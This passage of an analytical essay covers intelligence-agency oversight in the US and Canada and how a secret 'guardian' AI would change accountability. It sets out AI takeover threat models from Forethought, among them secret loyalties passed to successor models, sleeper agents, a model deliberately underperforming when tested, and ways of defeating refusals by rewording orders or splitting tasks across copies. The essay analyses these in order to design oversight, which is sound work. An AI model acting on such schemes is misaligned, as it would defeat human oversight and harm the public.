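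The Supreme Court decided the related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026. It voted six to three to strike down a law that let the President dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, and it overruled a precedent from 1935. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the majority reasoned that anyone who exercises executive power must answer to the President, and that this power includes making binding rules and suing companies. The oversight board reads classified files, gives advice and publishes reports, but it does not make binding rules or sue companies, so its members can argue that the ruling does not cover them. They would still have to persuade judges that Congress meant to protect their jobs even though it did not say so.

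The board's case was still open on 13 November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to side with the dismissed members. Four days later, a panel of that court considered removals at two obscure boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026).

Requiring a quorum before an agency can act is one option the Congressional Research Service offers legislators. For a regulator, this limits the President, who cannot use the agency's powers until the Senate has confirmed enough members. But it strengthens the President against a watchdog board, because dismissing members and not replacing them can stop the board from acting.

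The board's staff kept publishing under rules that the full board had adopted in October 2024. In April 2026 they issued a report on Section 702, which Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes as largely favourable. In it they warned that the fall in FBI searches for Americans could cause the government to miss threats. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of one member. Their objection does not show that the warning is wrong, but the board had no other members who could dissent. When the board reviewed the telephone programme in 2014, readers could compare the majority's reasoning with two dissents.

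The board lacked a quorum for about three of the nine years from January 2017 to April 2026. Having several watchdogs should make such gaps less dangerous, but it helps much less if one president disables them together, as with the dismissals of January 2025. Two watchdogs that were each out of action a third of the time would both be out at once only a ninth of the time if the causes were unrelated, but a third of the time if the same president disabled both.

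Auditors who work for Congress have more secure jobs but weaker access to records. The President cannot dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), but its auditors depend on agencies to hand over records. When GAO tried in 2026 to find out who had worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's project to cut the federal government, ten agencies gave the information late or not at all. In a separate review of six agencies, the auditors could not establish how much access DOGE had gained to government computer systems or whether it had followed security rules, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta 2026). Two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate.

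NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that the watchdog's general counsel told staff of "outright denials", some for records that agencies had previously supplied without trouble. Some agencies argued that a request from a committee's senior minority-party member did not count. That argument will be little use against Democrats once they take over the committees in January 2027. These audits were mostly of ordinary departments, and an agency that can also cite classification has another reason to refuse.

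The events of 2025 and 2026 differ from the neglect that Johnson's theory describes. Legislators who have lost interest can regain it after the next scandal. But if the courts extend *Slaughter* to the executive branch's internal watchdogs, Congress could no longer stop a president from dismissing them.

### Canada's stronger reviewers

Canada strengthened its independent review in the same period, but with setbacks. The review committee created in 1984 could examine only the new civilian intelligence agency. In 2006 an inquiry recommended much broader review, after Canadian police passed faulty information to the United States about Maher Arar, whom American officials sent to Syria, where he was tortured. In 2012 the government abolished the intelligence agency's separate inspector general, and Parliament did not act on the inquiry's recommendation until 2019.

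The result was the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), which can review national security work anywhere in the federal government, hears complaints from the public and reports to Parliament. Its members serve fixed terms, and the government cannot dismiss them at will. The law also gives it timely access to all information held by the bodies it reviews, except cabinet secrets. It completed nine reviews in 2024, according to its *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2024* (2025).

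The same reform created an Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who must approve certain intelligence activities before they begin. Wark's *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key* contrasts this role with that of the review bodies, which examine events afterwards. Narcity's *Intelligence commissioner decisions hit new high* reports that the commissioner issued 14 decisions in 2025, the most in any year so far. This total reflects his caseload and doesn't show how strictly he judged each case.

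NSIRA's legal right to information has not guaranteed it access. Malone (2025), in *6 years on, Canada’s intelligence watchdog says it still struggles*, reports that NSIRA complained of "institutional resistance" from the security agencies. NSIRA can at least complain publicly as an institution. LeBlanc told Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* that the one remaining member of the American board could issue statements only in her own name.

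## What changes when the secret guardian is an AI

Reviewers in Ottawa and Washington depend on people inside the agencies who write the files, answer questions and occasionally refuse an order or call a reporter. A guardian AI would do many of those people's jobs. That would make some problems of secrecy worse than they were at the CIA, but it could also give overseers better records than any human agency has kept.

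### Fewer people to talk or refuse

SHAMROCK needed clerks to sort telegrams and analysts to read them. An AI system could do both jobs, so only its maintainers and the readers of its reports would need to know about a similar programme. A secret shared by ten people is much less likely to leak than one shared by thousands. The electricians at the data centre would know that the system existed, but not what it was used for. The remaining insiders might also be the least likely to object, since many would have set up the programme or gained from it.

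Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a similar point about refusal in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), an analysis of how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, and their reluctance to obey unlawful orders limits what he can do. If AI systems replace them, he no longer has to persuade people to carry out those orders.

A large staff is a better safeguard against unlawful operations than many copies of one AI system. Suppose an unlawful operation needs twenty officers, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. Suppose instead that twenty copies of one AI system do the work, and there is a 10 percent chance that its training makes it refuse such an order. Because the copies share the same training, they will probably all refuse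 or all comply, so the chance of any refusal stays near 10 percent.

This uniformity would help the public if the developers had trained the system well, because an official who met a refusal could not turn to a more obliging colleague. But he could reword the order and try again. If the system refuses 99 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts give him a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A human officer would remember the earlier requests and might report them, but a copy that starts afresh each time would not remember them. An official who controls the model could also retrain it until it stopped refusing. AI therefore weakens refusal as a check unless someone other than the official controls the training.

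### Copies that know only their own task

The engineer and the accountant in the missile-parts example work in separate compartments, but they could have lunch together, and over the years they might work out what they were part of. Copies of an AI system exchange information only if someone connects them, so an operator could break an unlawful job into hundreds of harmless-looking pieces and give each to a separate copy.

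A copy of an AI can refuse only what it recognises as wrong, so tightly restricting what each copy knows would stop even a well-trained system from refusing some wrongful orders. Forethought acknowledges that a system may lack the context to judge whether an order is illegal, and that some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions.

Anyone who can read the logs of all the copies can reassemble information divided among them, perhaps within minutes. Nobody could do that with the memories of a hundred officers. If only the operator has the logs, compartments among copies give the operator an even greater advantage over everyone else than compartments among people do. Much of that advantage disappears if an independent overseer also has the logs.

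### Nobody to share the blame

In the earlier model of chosen ignorance, managers avoided looking at a secret pilot study because the researcher would take most of the blame for it. Nobody can jail or sue an AI system, so a manager cannot leave part of the blame with it in the same way. This might make managers more careful, but it might also give them a better excuse. They could say that nobody had expected the system to behave as it did, and investigators would have no one like Sidney Gottlieb to question.

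Suppose a minister tells a guardian AI to stop a terrorist group and asks to see only the results. The system taps the telephones of a hundred innocent people. The minister didn't order the taps or know about them, although he could have read a record of every one. A law could treat him as knowing whatever was in the logs he had a right to read. This rule would be fairer here than in a human agency, where a subordinate can hide a project from a conscientious superior. Without the rule, AI would probably make it easier for superiors to remain deliberately ignorant, since they would no longer need to find a discreet subordinate willing to take the risk.

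### A record of every action

Intelligence officers choose what to write down and sometimes destroy it later. Software can automatically record each instruction it receives, each file it opens and each action it takes, and send copies to several places. Of the mechanisms seen in the history of the intelligence agencies, this loss of records is the one AI could most plausibly reverse. Investigators looking into an AI-run MKULTRA could see who had asked for the experiments and in what words, unless someone had switched off the logging or destroyed every copy.

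Reading all of an AI guardian's records would be difficult. If a million copies of a system each wrote 10,000 words a day, they would produce ten billion words daily. A person might read 100,000 words in a working day, so keeping up would take 100,000 people. Overseers would have to read samples or rely on another AI system to find the important passages.

The logs could also be incomplete, as the FBI's count of its searches was. In 2026 both METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported weaknesses in the monitoring of advanced AI.

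Officials may not be keeping even basic records of their conversations with AI. In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House how it preserves President Trump's conversations with chatbots. In *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, Wilkinson (2026) reports that they were concerned about an Oval Office meeting in December 2025. According to press accounts, Trump had spent hours talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, and had asked how Venezuelans would react to the capture of President Maduro. Congress could have called a human adviser to testify about such a conversation. A chatbot transcript would be better evidence than an adviser's memory, but only if somebody had kept it. Raskin and Garcia argued that a 1978 law on presidential records covers both Trump's questions and the chatbot's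 answers.

### Three routes to private control

In an April 2025 analysis, Forethought identified three ways AI could help a small group, or even one person, take over a country. The analysis assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which was well beyond what AI could do at the time.

Under *singular loyalty*, an institution's AI systems openly obey its leader. Suppose an army buys robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first when they conflict. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out. Singular loyalty can arise without secrecy, since a popular president could demand obedient systems in public, but secrecy makes the gap in the instructions harder to notice. A lawyer or an opposition legislator who could read the instructions could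 point out the gap before the army used the robots, but if the instructions were classified, most people would learn of it only after the robots had followed an illegal order.

AI could let one person create a *secret loyalty* without human help. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive replaces a company's engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation does the same to its successors, until some of them run military equipment. This would be about as deep as a secret could be, because only one human would know it. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, although in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

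Nobody knows whether better systems will make hidden loyalties harder to find, because detection methods should improve too. Forethought is more worried that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or that the company will not show them the model's internal workings and training data. Compartmentation would make this lack of access normal. An auditor cleared to see the finished model but not its training data would be like the legislators who learned the aim of the missile-parts sale but not who ran it.

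Classification would create the *exclusive access* route most directly, because a need-to-know rule limits who may use the system. Companies already run new models internally for months before releasing them. As models become more dangerous, companies and governments will have good reasons to restrict access further, but an executive could claim an exemption to work faster, and a head of state could claim one on national security grounds. They might also be able to hide how capable their systems were, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly when outsiders tested it.

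Forethought combines the three routes in a story set in 2030. The US government puts all its most advanced AI work into one project under a scientist called Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, has them build a hidden loyalty into everything they make, and eventually surrounds the White House with the army's robots.

This could happen only if nobody objected when the researchers left, every audit missed the hidden loyalty, and the army depended on a single project. A story cannot show how likely that combination is, and most of Forethought's case rests on reasoning and invented scenarios like this one. But whoever controls a guardian AI could abuse it in smaller ways without attempting a coup. They could use it to read a rival's messages, as several presidents' officials did with human staff, which would require only access to the messages and secrecy.

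### Safeguards and what classification does to them

Forethought recommends rules requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone evade security controls or plant a hidden loyalty. Developers would put these rules in their contracts with governments and in a model specification, which describes how a system should behave. Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the model, its training data and, ideally, the code that produced it.

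Other measures are meant to restrain the people at the top of a project. Different teams would control different stages of development, several people would have to approve access to a model without safety limits, and security would have to hold against senior executives as well as foreign spies. Developers would also compute a hash of the finished model and store that hash in several places. As with a sealed record, checking against the hash later would reveal any change to the model, but not whether the original could be trusted.

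All of this could work inside a classified project if the auditors had clearances. Forethought's other main proposal, to share information and access, conflicts with classification. Forethought wants many employees, officials, outside experts and legislators from all major parties to know what the most advanced systems can do. It also wants several bodies to have access to dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, so that no single group controls them. Each additional body makes theft more likely, but Forethought accepts some of this risk because it considers access by a single actor especially dangerous. It also warns against denying everyone access unless the restrictions are impossible to evade, since the first person to get around them would be the only one with access.

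The same trade-off applies to a single national or international AI project. It might be easier to protect from theft and would not have to race against rivals, so it could spend more time on safety. But outsiders would have no comparable system to check it with. Forethought therefore advises against centralising AI development unless it is needed to reduce other risks. It recommends that legislative committees, courts and preferably allied countries oversee any project that goes ahead.

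A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought answers that some can be changed only with another party's consent, and that many people would abuse power only if given an easy opportunity. Glennon made a similar assumption about presidents, which Trump's dismissals in 2025 and 2026 contradicted.

### The AI as subordinate, witness and auditor

A guardian AI could also be easier to hold to account than a human agency. It would have no career to protect, so it could refuse an unlawful order that a frightened officer would obey. If the logging ran on separate machines, it could not quietly agree with colleagues to leave something out of the file. Forethought suggests "AI whistleblowing", in which a system automatically alerts independent people when somebody asks it to help with a coup.

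An automatic alert could avoid some of the obstacles that human whistleblowers face. An AI system could alert a judge and legislators from both parties at the same time, without going through the agency's head first, and it would have no pension to lose. But false alarms could be a problem. If a system handled a million requests a day and wrongly reported one in 10,000, the recipients would get 100 false alarms every day. If genuine abuse occurred once a year, they would get about 36,500 false alarms for every genuine case, and would probably stop reading the alerts.

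AI could help most where overseers have too much to read. An AI auditor could probably read the millions of pages behind the Senate's study of CIA interrogations in days instead of years, and compare every claim the agency had made to Congress with the underlying cables. It could also examine a compartmented program without giving another person access. A committee might ask whether any operation in the past year had targeted an American without a court order, receive the answer and a reference to the relevant files, and then delete the copy of the AI that had read them. This would weaken a common argument for keeping overseers out, that every extra reader may leak.

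These benefits depend above all on who sets the system's instructions. The effect of a rule to obey the law depends on whose reading of the law the system accepts. CIA officers knew that opening mail was illegal, so a system that reliably refused unlawful orders would have refused to do it. The same system would probably have carried out the waterboarding, which Justice Department lawyers had approved, and collected everyone's telephone records, which a secret court had approved. AI would enforce known rules more consistently than people do, but it would not correct a bad rule that the authorities had secretly adopted.

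If only the agency's director can read the logs, complete records help the director watch the staff but don't help the public. Overseers need their own copies, the right to search them without asking first, and an AI auditor that the agency did not build. Forethought points out that if a project audits itself with its own systems, the auditor may have the same hidden loyalty as the model it is examining. An independent auditor of similar ability would have to come from a rival developer, which is another reason to have more than one developer.

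### Mythos and the NSA

No guardian AI exists, but companies and governments already restrict access to powerful models. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), Anthropic withheld the first version of its Mythos model from the public because criminals or spies could have used it to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems. Free Press Journal's *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that Anthropic named only 12 of them and that a source said the NSA was among the others. The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access, according to the Denver newspaper Westword.

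The NSA has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a senior member of the Senate's intelligence committee, said the agency's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One (2026) reports that an unnamed official later told a journalist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of a security test on internal networks. Readers could not tell whether the senator or the executive branch was right about the results of the secret test.

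In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models", without naming the companies involved. Access can mean using a model through the company's own service, running it on government computers or testing it for weaknesses, and each gives the agency a different degree of control. There is a good case for some access, because the NSA has expertise in code-breaking and would have to defend government networks against these models. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to see such models early, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

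### An unpublished system of review

The NSA's role comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order calls this arrangement voluntary and rules out using it to create a licensing system. It does not require anyone to report the results to Congress or the public.

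Officials completed the rules for this arrangement, called the framework, in August but did not publish them. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that just because the rules were unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers only closed models, which users cannot download. It limits employees' access during the review and requires detailed logs of who uses a model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September adds that companies at the August briefing had to rely on memory because they could not scan or photograph the document, and that the document contained no process for reporting accidents to the public.

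| Part of the review | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Tests of hacking ability | Nothing official, because they are classified |
| Threshold for covering a model | Nothing official; developers learn it "as appropriate" |
| Framework | Press accounts of an unclassified but unpublished document |
| Logs of who used a model | Only that the framework requires them |
| Models that officials slowed or rejected | One press account, without names |

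It is not clear how much the companies have agreed to. The White House announced no agreements after the August meeting, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or held back several of them. If this is right, a voluntary programme is working partly as a licensing system, which the order said it would not become. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, had warned Semafor in August about a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

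VandeHei also describes a secret with a better justification. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether they all did. The progress stayed secret for months, until the NSA issued a public warning in early December and Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Keeping a weakness secret for a few months can protect people while engineers fix it. That does not explain why the government keeps its rejection of models secret, and VandeHei, who approves of the NSA's work, could not find out why.

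The public has fewer independent results to compare with the NSA's. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter about reports that officials had told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its findings. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Some AI safety commitments are public. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a plan that six companies signed in September 2026 to set up independent audits and internal controls. In December they promised to hire external auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Jay Clayton, who chairs the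 task force that agreed these dates, is the Director of National Intelligence and oversees the NSA.

### Who may limit the government's use

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about who should write the rules for a powerful AI system. In contract talks early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages the military's suppliers from using its products.

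Courts have since reached different conclusions about two versions of the designation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November 2026. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

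The government's concern is reasonable. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and no democracy should want a supplier to be able to change a weapon's behaviour during a war. But under an "all lawful purposes" rule, the government's own lawyers would usually decide what was lawful, often in classified opinions. A contract that names forbidden uses gives an outside party a reason to object before a court or committee has heard of the problem.

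Another part of the government seems to have accepted limits. In May The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a planned classified contract with Anthropic omitted the phrase "any lawful use" and would bar the use of Anthropic's model on Americans' data. Officials said the White House wanted other companies to sign similar contracts. The two cases partly support Forethought's claim that a government cannot change contract terms on its own. The Pentagon could not force Anthropic to accept its terms, but it could punish the company for refusing and look for a more willing supplier.

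### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

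OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks might do little harm to a historical study, but if an assessment is delayed until after a model's release, readers learn about any danger too late to argue against releasing it.

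These evaluators can see more than most outsiders, and they can embarrass a company by publishing what they find. Under Bovens's definition, they are part of an accountability relationship because they can ask questions and pass judgement. But they cannot order a company to stop, and a company that wants a passage removed helps decide whether that passage is confidential. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, they work under an agreement with the company they examine.

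Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October, about a month before it announced these agreements, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company told the Associated Press that an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

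The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing what the researchers sent and what the policies allowed. Both accounts may be partly true, since employees can break a real confidentiality rule while doing something useful, and colleagues may become more cautious whatever the reason for a dismissal.

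### How far a closed model resembles a classified guardian

A company with a closed AI model controls information and access much as a secret agency does. It holds the model, the training data and the results of its own tests, decides which employees may use its strongest systems, and chooses most of what outsiders learn. Its overseers therefore rely largely on the company's own account, as a legislature relies on the CIA's account of a covert operation.

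The public knows that AI companies exist, roughly what they are building and who runs them, so most of their secrets are shallow. Several companies have models of similar ability, and each has a reason to expose a rival's false claims. Once a model is on sale, millions of customers can discover faults that its developer missed or left out of a report. A guardian AI might have no rival and no customers, and unlike a commercial model, it might have authority to act against people without anyone's approval.

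The resemblance is therefore weak for a chatbot on public sale and much stronger for an unreleased model that only a few employees and the NSA can use. Few people can test such a model, and the government can add criminal penalties to a company's confidentiality rules. An engineer who told a reporter in the autumn of 2026 that her company's model might help break encryption would have risked her job. If the government had classified the finding and given her access under a security clearance, she could have gone to prison.

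## Whether a protective superintelligence needs secrecy

Only some facts about a guardian AI would be dangerous to publish, but its operators would probably classify nearly all of them, as people who run secret programmes tend to do. The table lists eight things they might hide. It assumes that the guardian is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every task.

| What they hide | Who gains from hiding it | How long the reason lasts |
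|---|---|---|
| Its existence | The builders, who may fear an attack; later, mainly whoever controls it | Until it can survive an attack |
| Its mandate | Anyone who wants to use it for something else | There is no good reason at any time |
| Its rules | The public, for exact alarm thresholds; otherwise its controllers | For thresholds, until someone changes them |
| Its capabilities | The public, if enemies could exploit a gap | Until the gap closes |
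| Its methods | The public, while knowing them helps people evade it | Until new methods replace them |
| Its current targets | The public, and suspects who turn out to be innocent | Until the investigation ends |
| Dangerous knowledge | Almost everyone | Until a defence exists, which may be never |
| Its past decisions | Informants and bystanders in the files; officials who made mistakes | Months or a few years, but longer for names |

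These entries are judgements, since nobody has run such a system. The arguments behind them come from cryptography, game theory and political philosophy.

### What a warning can give away

Criminals and hostile states change their behaviour when they learn how they are being watched. Suppose the guardian raises an alarm whenever a customer orders more than a certain amount of a chemical. A terrorist who knows the amount can avoid the alarm by placing several smaller orders. The public therefore has an interest in keeping the exact amount secret, but not in hiding that the guardian monitors chemical orders.

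Some knowledge is dangerous even if nobody is trying to evade the guardian. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. A *data hazard* is specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a skilled person can work them out after hearing it or after learning that someone else has succeeded. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points to a fact that is already public. For example, a public warning about the worst of many possible weapons saves an attacker the work of identifying it.

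A guardian could reveal a danger by acting against it, just as it could by issuing a warning. Suppose one of 1,000 lines of biological research leads to an easily made weapon. If the guardian stops only that line, everybody knows where to look. If it stops 100, including that one, an attacker still has 100 to search, but 99 harmless lines have ended and nobody can tell the scientists why. The scientists cannot challenge the decision without knowing the reasons for it, so somebody independent would have to see those reasons on their behalf.

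Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) shows how hard it is to keep a dangerous discovery secret. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work that might lead to a bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom imagines that one could be made with only a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Few colleagues would stop publishing unless Szilard explained the danger, and explaining it would spread the recipe. A government that banned nuclear physics could not give its reasons either, and the students it expelled would keep guessing at them until some got it right.

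Bostrom concludes that censorship is at best a stopgap, because other people can rediscover the secret. Clumsy censorship can also draw attention to the secret, as when Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Even so, temporary secrecy may last long enough to build a defence. The weaknesses in encryption that AI companies found in 2026 stayed secret for some months before the public warning. Knowledge of how to make a weapon easily might have to stay secret for much longer, and this is the strongest case for secrecy in the table. It justifies hiding the recipe and anything that could lead someone to it, but not who may instruct the guardian or what happened to the people the guardian stopped.

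### Hiding the guardian itself

If a rival government knew that a guardian was being built and expected it to give its owner permanent dominance, it would have a strong reason to sabotage the data centres before the system was finished. The builders might therefore want to keep the guardian's existence a deep secret until it could defend itself.

Defenders of this kind of secrecy can point to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska discusses their argument in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026). One defender, Gabriel Schoenfeld, holds that self-preservation is a democracy's most fundamental business, so the country's survival outweighed the public's right to know.

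Mokrosinska doubts that necessity can give a government authority to act in secret. The argument from necessity needs a threshold of danger above which the usual duty of openness no longer applies. When an unforeseen threat appears, officials can argue that the threshold was set too high and lower it, and they can do the same for the next threat. Her example is British Cabinet minutes, which the government may withhold by veto in "exceptional circumstances". The Information Commissioner complained that if ministers kept using the veto in most such cases, the most important minutes would always count as exceptional.

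She does not conclude that a state must never act this way. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Owen between justification, which rests on reasons available before the act, and vindication, which comes afterwards if people have no reason, all things considered, to regret what their government did. A vindicated act is still wrong, but people are glad that someone did it. On this view, the builders of a secret guardian would be gambling that the public would forgive them. The public could forgive them only if it eventually learned what they had done and still had the power to punish them. A guardian that stayed hidden could therefore never be vindicated, and one that answered only to its builders might leave nobody able to punish them.

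The Manhattan Project is also weak evidence that such secrecy works against a rival. Bostrom notes that spies inside the project helped the Soviet Union build a bomb, which would have taken another year or two without them. American voters learned of the project much later than Soviet leaders did. A guardian might be even harder to hide, because it would probably need large data centres, a lot of electricity and many specialised chips. A rival that discovered it would have reason to assume the worst about its purpose.

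### Why publicity can strengthen protection

If nobody knows that the guardian can detect a bioweapon being built, it may catch the builder, but it will not deter anyone from trying. Publishing its existence, its mandate and a rough account of its capabilities would therefore deter some attackers, with little risk once the guardian could survive an attack by a rival government. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may belong to an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would cause mass destruction even if they were certain to be caught, so a guardian could not rely on deterrence alone.

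Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy will learn how a system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a good military cipher. The second, as quoted in Tel Aviv University's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that the method must not require secrecy and should cause no problem if it falls into the enemy's hands. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can change, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "The enemy knows the system."

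The practical reason is that an army can change a key in minutes but may need months to replace all its cipher machines after one is captured. Under the principle, designers should assume that the method is public, but they do not have to publish it. Publishing it has a separate advantage, because outside experts can look for flaws before an enemy finds them.

The principle does not transfer perfectly to an AI, because a good cipher stays secure after an enemy has studied every detail of it, and nobody has shown that an AI model does. Someone with a copy of the guardian could test millions of disguises on it in private until one fooled it. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, therefore resemble a key that is very expensive to change, and there is a good case for protecting them. That case does not extend to its mandate, its general rules or the names of the people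 who may instruct it, because a well-designed guardian would stay safe after those were published.

### One guard and two targets

Game theory gives an example of protection that works even if the attacker knows the plan. One guard protects two buildings, and the loss from a successful attack is 2 at the first and 1 at the second. Each day the guard stands at one building and stops any attack there. The attacker chooses one building without seeing where the guard is.

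If the guard is at the first building with probability *p*, the expected loss is:

- 2(1 − p) from an attack on the first building
- p from an attack on the second building

An attacker who knows *p* picks the building with the larger expected loss, so the guard does best by making the two losses equal. This happens when 2(1 − *p*) = *p*, or *p* = 2/3.

| The guard's plan | Loss if he attacks the first | Loss if he attacks the second | Loss from a well-informed attacker |
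|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the first | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always at the second | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| At the first with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The guard can publish the odds, and the attacker's expected damage is still at most 2/3, but the daily draw has to stay secret. If the attacker could see it each morning, he would always choose the unguarded building. The expected loss would then be 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, which is worse than keeping the guard at the first building every day.

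The draw needs to stay secret only until the day is over. The guard can then publish it without helping the attacker predict the next day's draw, because each draw is independent. Publication also lets the public check the guard's honesty. Over 300 days, the guard should be at the first building about 200 times, and the count would rarely differ from that by more than 20 by chance. A count of 150 would show that the guard was not following the published plan. Sealing each draw in advance with a cryptographic commitment would prevent the guard from altering the record.

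Publishing the odds can also prevent the attack. Suppose the attacker loses 3 if he meets the guard and otherwise gains an amount equal to the damage he does. At the published odds he expects to lose 4/3 at the first building and 1/3 at the second, so he does not attack. If the odds are secret and he wrongly believes that the guard never leaves the first building, he attacks the second. He succeeds two times out of three, so secrecy raises the public's expected loss from 0 to 2/3.

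Secrecy could instead help the guard, who might predict the attacker's mistake and wait at the second building. But this works only if the guard knows what the attacker believes, whereas the published plan limits the loss regardless of those beliefs.

The example depends on several assumptions:

- Both sides know the two targets and agree on what they are worth.
- The attacker strikes one building, once, and cannot see the guard first.
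- The guard always stops an attack at the building where he stands.
- Nobody can predict or tamper with the random draw.

The first assumption is the least realistic for a guardian AI. If the AI were the first to discover some way of starting a pandemic, publishing the probability that it checks for that method would reveal to attackers that the method exists. Publishing a plan is therefore better suited to dangers that everyone already knows about.

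An average loss of 2/3 may also be intolerable if a loss means millions of deaths. Randomising would then make the best use of too few guards, but getting more guards would be better.

Officials may also want to hide the odds because people who work in the second building might object if they learned that they have a guard only one day in three. But the public is entitled to debate the odds, and hiding them would protect officials from objections more than it would protect the building.

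### Deciding in public what to hide

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a democracy may keep a policy secret if the secrecy is necessary and the decision to keep it secret is itself public. Citizens can then debate whether the government should have secrets of that kind, for how long, and who should check them, without learning the secrets themselves.

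Several items in the table could pass this test. A legislature could openly debate a law that let the guardian hide the names of suspects for a year, or its detection methods for five. It could also debate letting the guardian hide recipes for weapons of mass destruction, provided that independent experts confirmed that everything withheld as a recipe was one.

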